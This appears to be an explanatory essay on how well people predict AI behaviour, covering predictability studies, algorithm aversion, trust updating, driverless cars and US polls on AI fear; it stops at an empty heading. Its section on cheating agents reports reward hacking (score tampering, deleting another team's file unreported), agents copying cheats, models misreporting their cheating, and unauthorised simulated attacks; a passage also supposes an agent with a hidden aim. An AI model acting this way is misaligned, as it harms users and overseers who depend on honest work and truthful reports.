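People are poor judges of how well they can predict an AI system. One experiment found almost no correlation between how predictable a system seemed and how predictable it was. People also make systematic mistakes about language models, such as expecting a model to make the same choices they would. Models have become much more accurate since researchers first documented some of these mistakes, but AI agents still differ greatly in how often they cheat on a task.

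### A questionnaire for perceived predictability

To measure perceived predictability, Schuff and colleagues wrote 60 statements and cut them to six with the help of experts, interviews and a trial with 200 crowdworkers. One of the six is "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and their score is the average. Two statements cover predictability overall, two cover whether the person has seen enough of the system, and two cover how consistent and explainable its behaviour is.

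In the trial, participants saw a fictional program sort coloured shapes into class A or class B. The program's five versions differed in how consistently they sorted the shapes and how many examples people saw. Scores were about two points higher for a consistent version with plenty of examples than for a very random one. Doubling the examples of a partly random version raised scores by only half a point, which could have been chance.

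The three pairs of statements correlated with one another at about 0.89, so participants hardly distinguished between having seen too little of the program and the program being random.

### When feelings and forecasts diverge

Schuff and colleagues then gave 200 participants a working program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It added up the scores of individual words, which gave it some regular quirks. For example, it classified "I do not like it!" as negative but "I don't like it!" as positive.

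Each participant saw 20 reviews with the program's verdicts, half of which were wrong, then forecast its verdicts on new sentences and filled in the questionnaires. There were eight groups of 25. Six groups saw the consistent version with no explanation, a heatmap highlighting the words that mattered most, or a bar chart of the same information. Three of these six groups could also type in their own sentences. The other two groups got no explanations and saw versions with a medium or large amount of random noise added to the word scores.

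The table shows how noise and the form of explanation affected perceived predictability and forecast accuracy. The effect sizes are converted from the coefficients of the paper's statistical models, and the heatmap figure applies to people who did not try out their own sentences.

| Change | Perceived predictability (1 to 7) | Accuracy of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random noise | No clear change | 15 to 17 percentage points lower |
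| Heatmap instead of bar chart | About 0.3 points higher | No clear change |

Across all participants, the correlation between perceived predictability and accuracy was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. People generally felt able to predict the program, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7.

People had noticed randomness in the trial with shapes. Schuff and colleagues suggest that they missed it in the reviews because of the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think one understands something in more detail than one does. People can easily tell that "Tasty food!" is praise, whereas they have no prior opinion about whether a red circle belongs in class A, so participants may have mistaken understanding a review for knowing how the program would classify it. The researchers did not test this explanation, but if it is right, people should be most overconfident about AI systems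 that work on familiar subjects.

People who felt better able to predict the program also trusted it more (correlation 0.56), but those who trusted it more made worse forecasts. The choice of test sentences may explain the worse forecasts. The consistent version misjudged half of the sentences, so anyone who assumed it was always right would have scored only 50%. The same assumption would produce good forecasts of a program that was nearly always right, so the result does not show that trusting people are generally worse at predicting AI.

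### Can perceived predictability still be informative?

Using a generalized additive model, Schuff and colleagues found that higher perceived predictability went with moderately better forecasts, despite the correlation of 0.05. Such a model estimates the link between each factor and the outcome as a curve, while holding the other factors constant.

A correlation measures only how well a straight line fits, so it can miss a link that a curve would show. If forecasts got worse as people's confidence rose from low to middling and then improved as it rose further, the best straight line could be almost flat. But the curve in this study was only slightly bent, so its shape is unlikely to be the full explanation.

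Holding trust constant may matter more. People who felt able to predict the program tended to trust it, and trust went with worse forecasts, so the two links could have cancelled each other out. A simpler model with straight lines shows how this works. Let *P* be perceived predictability, *T* trust and *A* accuracy, and let *r* with two of these letters be the correlation between them. The standardised link between *P* and *A* among people with equal trust is:

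*β* = (*r*<sub>PA</sub> − *r*<sub>PT</sub> × *r*<sub>TA</sub>) / (1 − *r*<sub>PT</sub>²)

The study found a correlation of 0.05 between how well users felt they could predict the program and how accurately they did so (*r*<sub>PA</sub>), and a correlation of 0.56 between that feeling and trust (*r*<sub>PT</sub>). If the correlation between trust and accuracy (*r*<sub>TA</sub>) were −0.2, the link between feeling able to predict the program and accuracy, with trust held constant (*β*), would be (0.05 + 0.11) / (1 − 0.31), or about 0.24. This is modest but larger than the plain correlation. Among users who trust a program equally, those who feel better able to predict it might then be slightly better at doing so. A company still could not use a high average score for this feeling as evidence that its customers can predict its product.

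The study has several limits. The researchers used a program far simpler than a language model so that the explanations would be accurate. The participants were crowdworkers who used it briefly, and with only 25 people in each group, the study could have missed moderate effects.

It is also less certain that noise left perceived predictability unchanged than that it made forecasts worse. The analysis controlled for scores on another questionnaire, which asked how transparent, understandable and predictable the program seemed. Those scores had a correlation of 0.86 with perceived predictability, so if noise had lowered both, controlling for one could have hidden the effect on the other.

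A small experiment with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had a similar result. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without seeing its explanation of an earlier answer, then after seeing it. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Practice may also have increased their confidence, because the explanations came in the second phase.

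Accuracy depended much more on the kind of follow-up question. With explanations, people predicted 84% of answers correctly when the question changed a quantity or degree, but only 40% when it reversed an assumption in the original. The answers were yes or no, so random guessing would average 50%.

### What people infer from one answer

Nobody can try a chatbot on every possible question, so users extrapolate from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this extrapolation the human generalization function in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* The function describes how strongly a person believes a model will answer one question correctly once she has seen its answer to another. For example, a user who sees a chatbot solve a college physics problem may become surer that it can do primary-school arithmetic without changing her view of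 its knowledge of Japanese literature.

The researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. People did not change their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to prompt a change and collected 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task. They then trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimates. The average predicted probability of a revision was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

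People often made reasonable inferences that were wrong for the model. Meta's 2023 model Llama-2 correctly worked out how much of an increase in income people would spend, but got a sum of small whole numbers wrong. It could identify Hume's view of the basis of morality, but failed to tell which of two short stories described a clear moral wrong. In both cases, seeing the correct answer made people more confident that Llama-2 would get the other question right.

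A more capable model can therefore be worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users of the first model soon learn to ask it only arithmetic questions, so they get no wrong answers. Users of the second may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they ask it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of its answers will be wrong.

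The researchers tested whether this happens with real models by scoring how well people's beliefs would match the answers of eight of them. Let *b* be the believed probability that an answer is correct, and let *y* be 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Before rescaling, the score for each answer is:

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

The number *α* sets how much a wrong answer counts relative to a right one. When *α* is 1, they count equally, which suits someone who uses a model whenever she is more than 50% sure its answer is right. When *α* is 99, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much, which suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, perhaps for medical advice.

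GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when right and wrong answers counted equally (0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1). At the 99% threshold it had the worst score (0.379), and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best (0.392). That gap is small, and GPT-4 still had the best score at the 90% threshold. The researchers also estimated people's beliefs with a model of the survey answers, and the participants had judged unnamed, hypothetical systems. Someone who had used GPT-4 for months might have known its weaknesses better.

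### Expecting AI to choose as people do

Users sometimes need to predict what a model will do when there is no correct answer, such as when they let an agent decide how much risk to take with their savings. In an experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), people made economic choices about risk, delayed payments, generosity and strategy. They then predicted what GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, would choose on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for close predictions.

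In every problem, people's average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Each person's predictions also leaned towards her own choices. He and colleagues describe these two tendencies with a formula for what a user expects the AI to do:

expected choice = *ρ* × own choice + (1 − *ρ*) × average human choice + *r* × bias

The bias is the difference between the AI's actual choice and the average human choice. A user who forecasts perfectly has *ρ* = 0 and *r* = 1. A higher *ρ* means she projects more of her own preferences onto the AI, and a lower *r* means she expects its choices to be closer to the average human choice than they are.

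Suppose the average person would give $40 of a windfall to charity, one user would give $60, and the AI would give $20. The AI's bias relative to the average person is then −$20. If the user's *ρ* is 0.5 and her *r* is 0.25, she will expect the AI to give $30 + $20 − $5 = $45, more than twice the $20 it would actually give.

Participants with more experience of AI did not appear to predict GPT-4o's choices any better. Other participants, who predicted people's choices instead, projected their own preferences to a similar extent but were considerably more accurate. Assuming that others are like oneself worked better for predicting people than for predicting GPT-4o.

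In the experiments on gadgets and robots, people felt better able to predict a thing after describing it in human terms, but the experiments left open whether their predictions were any better. He and colleagues did not vary how human GPT-4o seemed, but their results suggest that using oneself as a model for an AI can make it feel predictable while leading to poor forecasts.

He and colleagues also show mathematically that a modest improvement in an AI can leave its users worse off. When an AI's choices are very far from what a user wants, she may make her own decisions. If the AI's bias shrinks, she may start delegating to it, but if she underestimates the remaining bias, its decisions may be worse than her own. Newer models' choices may be closer to what people predict, but the researchers expect people to keep projecting their own preferences onto the AI, since users with different tastes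 will make different predictions about the same answer.

Using an AI system may teach people little about it if their impressions depend on what they expected. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people each used one of six language models for three tasks, after reading a web page that described the model accurately, oversold it or undersold it. Their performance on the tasks depended on the model's ability and not on the description, but it did not predict how their impressions of the model changed. Those changes depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they had felt while using it. The study measured impressions rather than forecasts, so it is only indirect evidence about predictability.

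### Errors on easy tasks

Early language models were predictably bad at arithmetic, so nobody relied on them to add. Later ones could add numbers of 50 digits or more but might still fail at 3,913 plus 92. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. They tested the models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information, and used people's judgements to estimate how difficult each question seemed.

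Models made more errors on questions that people thought were harder, so human expectations were somewhat useful. But in most of the tests, there was no level of difficulty at which users could safely assume that the answer would be right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. One exception was science, where GPT-4 answered the easier questions almost perfectly.

Training models to follow instructions also changed how they failed. Older models often gave no usable answer, which warned the user, while the newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. The people Zhou and colleagues asked to check the answers accepted many of the wrong ones. They were reliable enough only on easy sums and on a wider range of anagrams, where answers take little effort to verify.

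These results are out of date as a description of what models can do. Zhou and colleagues did not test models that use external tools or elaborate reasoning, and such models have since become standard. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, the reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 answered every question correctly on a reading test designed to be difficult for language models. When the test made rereading hard, people did worse than a range of models.

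An AI system can make fewer errors without the remaining ones becoming easier to predict. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over about two years, as agents and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy had risen much more. One of their measures was whether an agent still succeeds when a user rewords a request, for example by saying "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

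They also measured whether agents' confidence helps users tell successes from failures. They paired each success with each failure and calculated the share of pairs in which the agent had been more confident about the success. A score of 1 means confidence separates the two perfectly, and random confidence would produce 0.5. If an agent scores close to 1, its user can save time by checking only the work it was least sure of. The researchers named consistency and this kind of predictability as the areas most in need of work. They published in February 2026, so their results do not cover the latest models.

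A model can also be consistent without being easy to predict. In *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers*, ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek were tested on reviving newborn babies, three times each in English and Chinese. Their answers rarely changed between runs. But on a question about how much fluid to flush a dose of epinephrine with, DeepSeek was wrong all three times in English and right all three times in Chinese. ChatGPT was right every time in English and wrong in two of the three Chinese runs. A nurse who had checked either model repeatedly in one language would have had good reason to expect the same answer in the other, but probably wouldn't have got it.

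### How often do AI agents cheat?

Users of an AI agent need to foresee how it will carry out a task as well as whether it will succeed. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. This cheating, known as reward hacking, includes tampering with the program that scores the work or overstepping the limits of the task to reach a goal. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

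Gray Swan has run the test's 25 scenarios on 20 models. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged across the scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%, so models from the same company can also differ widely. Someone who knows only that they are using an AI agent, or even one of Google's, therefore knows little about how likely it is to cheat.

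Knowing how often a model cheats on average helps a person predict whether it will cheat. If she knows only that rate and has to guess the outcome of one run of a randomly chosen scenario from the test, her best strategy is to always guess the more common outcome. The table shows how often she would be right.

| Model | Cheating rate | Best guess | Guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Will not cheat | 99.2% |
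| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Will not cheat | 98.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Will not cheat | 92.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Will not cheat | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Will cheat | 62.8% |

Someone who always guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra will behave honestly would miss every case of cheating, and the average does not show which tasks to watch. A rate of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in just under 1% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a user whose work resembles that one scenario would face 25 times the average risk. A model that always cheated in the same 16 scenarios and never in the other nine would have a rate of 64%, but a user with a list of those 16 could foresee every case.

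An average rate also doesn't show how serious the cheating is. An agent that tampers with a practice test counts the same as one that deletes a colleague's files. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time could cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

### Do cheating rates hold in new situations?

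Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, presents Gray Swan's results as a warning about more serious work. The warning may be right, but it relies on an inference from one kind of task to another, and similar inferences misled people about Llama-2. A low rate of cheating calls for the same caution, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere.

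Experiments with groups of agents show that an agent's behavior can depend heavily on its setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

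The effect carried over to a new problem where agents had no teammates' work to copy. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. A company that had tested its agents only one at a time would have badly underestimated how often they would cheat as a team. But if it knew what each agent had seen, it could have predicted cheating much better than from the average rate alone.

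Measured rates may also be too low. The UK government's AI Security Institute used a language model to look for cheating in records of what other models had done in its tests. The institute treats the results as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss cases. All five leading models it tested cheated at least some of the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, the models admitted it less than half the time. Users therefore cannot rely on an agent's own account of its behaviour to predict what it will do next time.

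Users also have to relearn what to expect when a company replaces a model. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated security tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Someone who had learned over several months how an earlier model behaved could have been just as confident in predicting what GPT-6 Astra would do, even though they had less reason to be.

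## How do surprising errors change trust?

People often lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when a person would have made larger ones. Before seeing any mistakes, many prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. How far trust should fall depends on whether the mistake reveals something new about what the system will do next.

### Betting on a model after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between a statistical model and a human forecaster. In three of the five studies, participants predicted how successful real business students had been, using application data such as test scores and interview quality. In the other two, they estimated where US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population and the number of major airports.

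In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the results of the model's forecasts, the human's, both or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's or the human's forecasts would determine their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was someone else.

The model was more accurate than the humans in every study. The humans' average error was 15 to 29% larger in the studies about students and 90 to 97% larger in those about airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. The table shows the choices in the largest study, which was about airline passengers. The counts come from *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data.

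| Results participants had seen | Participants | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 267 | 54% |
| Their own | 261 | 60% |
| The model's | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

Across the five studies, 83% of participants who were shown both sets of results saw the model do better. The effect also appeared when the alternative to the model was another person's forecasts, so people's pride in their own judgement cannot fully explain it.

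Part of the explanation may be that people expected too much. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes a "perfect automation schema", the expectation that machines will perform flawlessly. In the largest study, participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right, and participants got about 2. Those who saw only the model's results reasonably lowered their estimate for it to 15, but this was still too high.

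The same people expected to rank only nine states exactly right themselves and rated their confidence in the model higher than their confidence in themselves (3.34 against 2.83 on a five-point scale), yet most bet on their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that the confidence ratings may not fully capture how much people dislike a model they have seen make mistakes. This dislike need not be permanent. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts.

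### When people prefer an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people took more advice from algorithms than from other people. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The researchers measured how far they moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and all received the same advice, "163 pounds", before guessing again. On average, they moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other people. The pattern was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs, and even how attractive one stranger would find another. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results about attraction,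 and on average the researchers expected people to rely more on advice from other people than on advice from an algorithm.

These findings are compatible with algorithm aversion, because the participants had not seen the algorithm's results. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues borrowed the airline task but gave no information about past accuracy. In that experiment, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Studies that ask people to choose between an algorithm and their own judgement may therefore partly measure overconfidence. Expertise can also lead people to discount advice. A group of US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people.

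Seeing a machine fail does not always stop people from relying on it. Ullrich and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers filled a building with smoke and set off a fire alarm. Participants followed an evacuation robot even if it had failed in an earlier demonstration, and even when they noticed it was going the wrong way. They had to act quickly and may have doubted their own sense of where to go.

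### Newer evidence, including on language models

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effects from experiments with 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (Cohen's *d* of −0.21). Their statistical output, *Descriptive Statistics*, shows that the aversion was weaker in work from 2020 onwards (−0.12) than in work from 2015 to 2019 (−0.42), and stronger for AI with extensive autonomy (−0.28) than for AI with limited autonomy (−0.05). Results varied so much that the effect in a new study could plausibly be anything from strong aversion (−1.20) to strong appreciation (0.78).

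Another meta-analysis, of 163 studies, tested the idea that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not need personal treatment. MIT's *How we really judge AI* presents this as a way to reconcile the 2015 and 2019 findings. By this account, someone might want software to check her tax return but a person to counsel her after a bereavement. However, both meta-analyses cover general preferences for AI or humans, so they do not isolate the effect of an error. The studies Zehnle and colleagues analysed were also all published by the end of 2023, before most people had much experience of chatbots.

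*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make blatant mistakes. A blatant mistake is one that even people with little expertise can confidently recognise, such as a model ranking Wyoming above California for airline passengers. Blatant mistakes reduced reliance more than equally large errors that were harder to spot, both for a predictive model and for a language model in a reasoning task. The experiments also suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion to algorithms in a direct replication of an influential earlier study.

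After a blatant mistake, people in two of the experiments avoided another person much as they avoided an algorithm. This casts doubt on the idea that people are especially unforgiving of machines. In the 2015 studies, people may have been unable to tell which of their own errors were foolish, or may have had excuses for them.

Other evidence suggests that people do judge machines more harshly, but partly because using a machine is less conventional. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025), 594 people read about a college that tested either an admissions officer or an algorithm. In every version, the officer or algorithm failed to identify 16 of the 30 former students in the test who had not graduated. Participants rated how serious and worrying this was on a six-point scale. They rated the algorithm's error 0.78 points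 worse than the officer's when they had read that humans usually did the job, but only 0.31 points worse when they had read that algorithms usually did it.

*The guarded engagement loop* points out that users of language models can also respond to an error by changing how they use the model, without giving up on it. A student who catches a chatbot inventing a reference might check every reference from then on but still ask the chatbot to explain statistics. An experiment that offers only a choice between the model and a human would miss this adjustment.

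### Do people want a predictable forecaster?

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020), which reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, found that people preferred methods whose performance varied more, all else being equal. This preference would put algorithms at a disadvantage because they are usually more consistent than human forecasters, even though that consistency should count in their favour if people want predictability.

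They explain this by diminishing sensitivity to error. In an example from Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and being off by 12. To see why this favours variability, suppose a person's displeasure at an error equals the square root of its size. Any curve that flattens out in this way has a similar effect.

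| Forecaster | Errors | Average error | Average displeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Always 4 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Variable | 0 half the time, 8 half the time | 4 | 1.41 |
| Variable and less accurate | 0 half the time, 10 half the time | 5 | 1.58 |

This person would prefer either of the variable forecasters to the steady one, even though one of them is less accurate on average.

In some of the experiments, participants chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that followed the best possible strategy. As the researchers made the outcome more uncertain, the algorithm's chance of a perfect forecast fell, and participants became more likely to choose their own predictions, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. No forecaster could have removed this uncertainty, so participants were reacting to unpredictable outcomes rather than to an inconsistent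 algorithm.

These results complicate the claim that people want predictability. A shop manager who rejects a sales model and trusts her own hunches has chosen the method with less predictable errors. But she might prefer a forecaster that was always right, and therefore perfectly predictable, and be relying on her hunches because no such forecaster exists. She may also feel that she can tell her good hunches from her bad ones, which would make her judgement seem more predictable to her than it is.

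The stakes also matter. In the shock experiments, surprises could only be unpleasant. But a forecaster whose accuracy varies may make an excellent prediction, and relying on one usually risks no more than a lost bonus. People would presumably be less willing to choose a surgeon whose results ranged from excellent to fatal.

The hope of a perfect forecast cannot fully explain algorithm aversion. In the largest of the 2015 studies, every group thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Yet even among people who thought this, 55% of those who had seen the model's results bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

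### Failure and surprise

Most errors are both failures and surprises, so it is hard to know whether people dislike the failure or the surprise. Bartneck and Mubin tried to separate the two in an experiment on patience. Participants gave a Lego robot spoken commands to steer it to coloured markers and make it shoot balls at a target. They did not know that a person in another room was controlling it. Each participant saw one of four kinds of behaviour.

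| | Functional | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Obeyed every command | Always did the opposite of one command, such as turning left when told to turn right |
| Unpredictable | Got 30% of commands wrong at random, then apologised and corrected itself | Got 30% of commands wrong at random and did not correct itself |

Between games, participants did a tedious task, supposedly to calibrate the robot's hearing. They judged whether the two tones in each pair were the same. The tones always differed, and the task continued until the participant said a pair matched, so the time it took served as a measure of patience.

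People kept going longer with the predictable robots, but whether the robot was functional or faulty made no clear difference. They also gave the predictable robots fewer commands and waited longer between commands. Some participants with the predictably faulty robot learned to avoid the command that failed. This suggests that a known fault can be easier to live with than random errors, even if the machine corrects them.

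The evidence is weak, however. Only about six people met each kind of behaviour, and the result for the tedious task was of borderline statistical significance. Participants who met the unpredictable robots may have been less patient simply because they saw more errors. Those robots got nearly a third of commands wrong, while one predictable robot made no errors and the other erred only on a command that people could avoid. A better test would give every participant the same number of errors and vary only whether the errors followed a pattern.

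### How far should trust fall after one error?

Probability theory offers a benchmark for a reasonable reaction. Suppose someone starts with a uniform prior, meaning that she considers every possible success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If each task has the same chance of success and the outcomes are independent, then after *s* successes and *f* failures she should expect the next task to succeed with probability:

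(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

After 99 successes, her expected success rate is 100/101, or 99.0%. If the next task fails, it drops to 100/102, or 98.0%. One failure after a long good record should therefore lower it by only about one percentage point. But her expected failure rate roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%, which could matter a great deal if each failure is serious. After only nine successes, one failure would lower her expected success rate from 90.9% to 83.3%.

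A larger fall is reasonable when an error reveals a whole class of failures. Suppose an office uses a program to summarise letters. It gets 99 English letters right, then fails on the first Polish one. If the manager has no other reason to think that skill in one language carries over to the other, she should treat them separately. Her estimate for English stays at 99.0%, but for Polish, with no successes and one failure, it is 1/3. If a fifth of future letters will be in Polish, her overall estimate should be:

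0.8 × 99.0% + 0.2 × 33.3% = 85.9%

One error has lowered the manager's confidence in the program by 13 percentage points instead of one, because she learned from it that her record covered only some of the work. Ullrich and colleagues warn against generalising too far in either direction. People who assume that a robot will do well in a new situation because it did well in an old one may later take a failure there as proof that it is useless everywhere.

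An error that reveals a hidden aim can justify an even larger fall. Imagine that a bookkeeper gives an AI agent access to the company's bank account for the first time. She thinks there is a 1% chance that it is secretly working for someone else. It then sends money to an unknown account and deletes the record. Suppose an honest agent would do this by accident once in 10,000 such tasks, and one with a hidden aim would do it once in ten. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hidden aim is now:

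(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) = 91%

A long record of correct invoices would do little to reassure someone who suspects an AI agent of having a hidden aim, because an agent with such an aim might also have done its routine work well. Not every alarming error implies a hidden aim, but people had more reason to revise their trust when AI models broke into real companies' systems during security tests in 2026 than they would have after an arithmetic mistake.

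It makes sense to react more strongly to a machine's error than to a person's if the machine will repeat it until someone changes its software, while the person will make it only once. Participants in the 2015 studies thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. But that belief could not justify their bets, because the model remained more accurate than the participants.

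### Driverless cars

The driverless taxi company Waymo has a long safety record and some conspicuous failures. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. It said that nobody was hurt and no cars collided.

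Several cars made a similar mistake, which suggests a class of failures. If every mile were an independent trial, these events would barely change an estimate based on 270 million miles, but an error by one car is also evidence about others that run the same software. A human driver who ignores a barrier reveals little about other drivers. A low average crash rate does not show how the cars will behave in a rare situation such as a police roadblock.

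California's response was close to the benchmark in one respect, because it restricted the cars on freeways, where the errors had happened, and left them on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week. It is less clear whether the ban made anyone safer, since some people who would have taken a driverless taxi on the freeway will instead travel with a human driver.

Many Americans were afraid of self-driving cars well before the ban. In surveys by the motoring organisation AAA, 68% of US drivers in 2023 and 61% in 2025 said they would be afraid to ride in one. Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis of experiments found the strongest average aversion to AI in transport (−0.80), but this figure comes from only seven effects and is very uncertain.

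Unpredictability is only one possible reason. Passengers in a driverless car also give up control. Most people still regard human driving as normal, so they may judge a machine's mistakes more harshly, as participants did in the admissions experiment. Chicago Booth suggests that people may resist self-driving cars because they think a human driver is more likely to make a perfect decision. The errors are also much easier to see than the benefits. A taxi that drives into a closed freeway makes the news, but nobody can identify the particular crashes that driverless cars prevented.

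## How much of the public's fear of advanced AI comes from unpredictability?

Most Americans say they are worried about advanced AI, but nobody has measured how much of this worry comes from unpredictability. Pollsters ask whether AI might end humanity, take jobs or escape human control, but they rarely ask whether people feel they can predict what it will do. Unpredictability probably adds to the fear, but the polls provide more direct evidence of worries about control, jobs, misuse and the companies that build AI.

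### What do Americans say they fear?

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a similar result from a September Politico poll, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

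Fewer people think such a catastrophe is likely. In a poll by the magazine The Argument, 27% of voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The table compares the three polls.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
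| Politico, September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults | How great is the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | About two-thirds at least moderate, including 17% "almost certain" |
| The Argument, May to June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |

The questions in the table are paraphrased. Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap, since people can be concerned about an outcome without expecting it to happen. The answers also don't support Landymore's headline that most Americans are "terrified". Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters thought extinction was likely but still ranked other issues higher. Many of them may rarely feel afraid of the threat they perceive.

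The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). In a CBS News poll published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

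In November 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023). According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives.

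Liberals and conservatives can use the same chatbots, so a change in how AI systems behave cannot by itself explain why only one group became more worried. Politics may explain part of the difference, since President Trump has opposed slowing AI development and liberals may have less faith that his government will keep AI safe. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), another September poll, found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

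### Do polls ask about predictability?

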